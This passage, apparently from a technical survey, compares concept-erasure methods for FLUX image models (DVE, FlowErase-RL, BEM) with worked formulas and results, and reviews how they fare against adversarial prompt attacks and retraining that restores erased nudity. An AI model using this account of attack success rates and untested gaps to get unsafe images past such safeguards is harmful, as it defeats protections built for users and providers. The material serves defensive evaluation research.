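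The training has two levels, one for erasing the concept and one for preserving everything else. The loss includes a term that acts on the attention maps and a contrastive term that compares the concept with irrelevant concepts. AdvUnlearn also has two levels, but its inner level is an attack.

Differential Vector Erasure (DVE) trains nothing and corrects the velocity during sampling. At each step, it runs the model on the user's prompt, on the unwanted concept and on a harmless anchor, such as "dressed" for "nudity". The difference between the last two velocities, $\Delta v=v_{\text{anchor}}-v_{\text{concept}}$, gives a direction away from the concept. (DVE's velocities point from noise towards the picture, the reverse of those above.) The method then measures how far the user's velocity $v$ points along this direction:

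$$a=\frac{v\cdot\Delta v}{\lVert\Delta v\rVert},\qquad v_{\text{new}}=v+\gamma(\tau-a)\frac{\Delta v}{\lVert\Delta v\rVert}\quad\text{if }a<\tau$$

A strongly negative $a$ means the picture is moving toward the concept. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ to −15 and the strength $\gamma$ to 3. Suppose velocities had two components, $\Delta v$ pointed along the first, and $v$ were (−20, 5). Then $a=-20$, which is 5 below the threshold, so the correction is 3 × 5 = 15 and the new velocity is (−5, 5). A velocity of (−10, 5) would stay the same because −10 is above the threshold.

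The threshold limits the damage to ordinary pictures. A version that corrected every velocity, at a slightly lower strength, left 22 exposed body parts on the I2P prompts, but its FID was 41.54. With the threshold, DVE left 146, compared with 605 for unmodified FLUX and 199 for EraseAnything, and its FID was 21.70. The two extra runs per step triple the time per picture, from 5.45 to 16.37 seconds. Correcting only the first 8 of 28 steps cuts this to 8.56 seconds but leaves 212 exposed parts. Like IRECE, DVE suits a hosted service better than an open release.

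*FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX.1 that needs fewer sampling steps. The model generates a group of pictures for a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. For nudity, the reward is

$$r=p_{\text{neutral}}-2\,p_{\text{sensitive}}+\operatorname{CLIP}(x,c^\top)$$

The first two terms are a detector's scores for the picture $x$. The third is a CLIP score, which measures how well the picture matches $c^\top$, a version of the prompt without the nudity. If two pictures both have a CLIP score of 0.3, and the detector scores the first 0.9 for neutral and 0.1 for sensitive, the first picture's reward is 1.0. If the second scores 0.2 and 0.8, its reward is −1.1, so the model learns to favour the first.

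A second reward, for prompts unrelated to the concept, keeps the pictures close to their prompts and to reference images. The program uses this reward more often when erasure is working well.

On I2P, this reduced the number of exposed body parts from 602 to 53, with a slightly better FID than the original model, but detections of male genitals rose from 4 to 11. The method also transferred poorly in the other direction, to Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it left only 29 exposed parts but worsened the FID from 34.86 to 56.38.

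BEM, from October 2026, returns to a target like ESD's but changes how the loss measures errors. The usual squared distance weighs errors equally in every direction. BEM learns a loss that can weigh errors along the concept's direction differently from other errors. In tests on bloody gore, 14.4% of its pictures were unsafe, compared with 53.9% for GEM, the method it builds on. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the rates were 3% for BEM and 17% for GEM. Preservation of other content improved for two concepts, stayed the same for one and got worse for two.

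### Which robustness tests the methods have faced

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested DVE on collections of adversarial prompts for nudity, including three from Ring-A-Bell:

| Model | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | Prompting4Debugging | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified FLUX.1-dev | 30.8% | 94.7% to 97.9% | 72.8% | 43.0% |
| ESD | 15.4% | 56.8% to 64.2% | 47.7% | 26.8% |
| EraseAnything | 11.2% | 58.9% to 67.4% | 40.4% | 21.8% |
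| DVE | 7.1% | 5.3% to 15.8% | 17.2% | 9.9% |

DVE clearly did best. *FlowErase-RL* reports an average of 8.73% over what appear to be the same collections, compared with 27.97% for DVE and 30.84% for EraseAnything, but it uses a different measure. Its 8.80% for I2P is the share of exposed body parts that remained after erasure (53 of 602), so a method can score 33% on this measure while producing nudity for only a few prompts in a hundred.

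The main experiments for DVE and FlowErase-RL use only such typed prompts. They include no learned embeddings and no further training of the erased model, and DVE's adversarial prompts were not fitted to DVE. This is a serious gap, since EraseFlow did much worse under a fresh search. EraseAnything has faced harder tests. Jiang and colleagues and Tae and colleagues each searched for new prompts against it and retrained its weights. Retraining brought back nudity 88.99% of the time in the Jiang study and 52.63% in the Tae study.

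None of this amounts to adversarial training. Leghettas and Püschel test BEM on prompts from three attacks but say they do not train against attacks. DVE involves no training, and neither of FlowErase-RL's rewards involves a search for adversarial embeddings. Tae and colleagues adapted EAP, an older method that runs an adversarial search during training, to FLUX. But EAP searches for the neighbouring concepts that erasure damages most, so that training can protect them.

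The formulas for training against adversarial embeddings can be applied to FLUX. RACE's search, for example, needs only the prediction error at a single step, which can be computed for a velocity as well as for a noise prediction. Training would take much more compute, since FLUX.1's transformer has about 12 billion weights and the search would have to cover the million numbers in T5's embedding instead of the 59,136 in CLIP's. A developer would also have to show that the attack used in training works on unmodified FLUX, because the model would learn nothing if the search found no adversarial embeddings.
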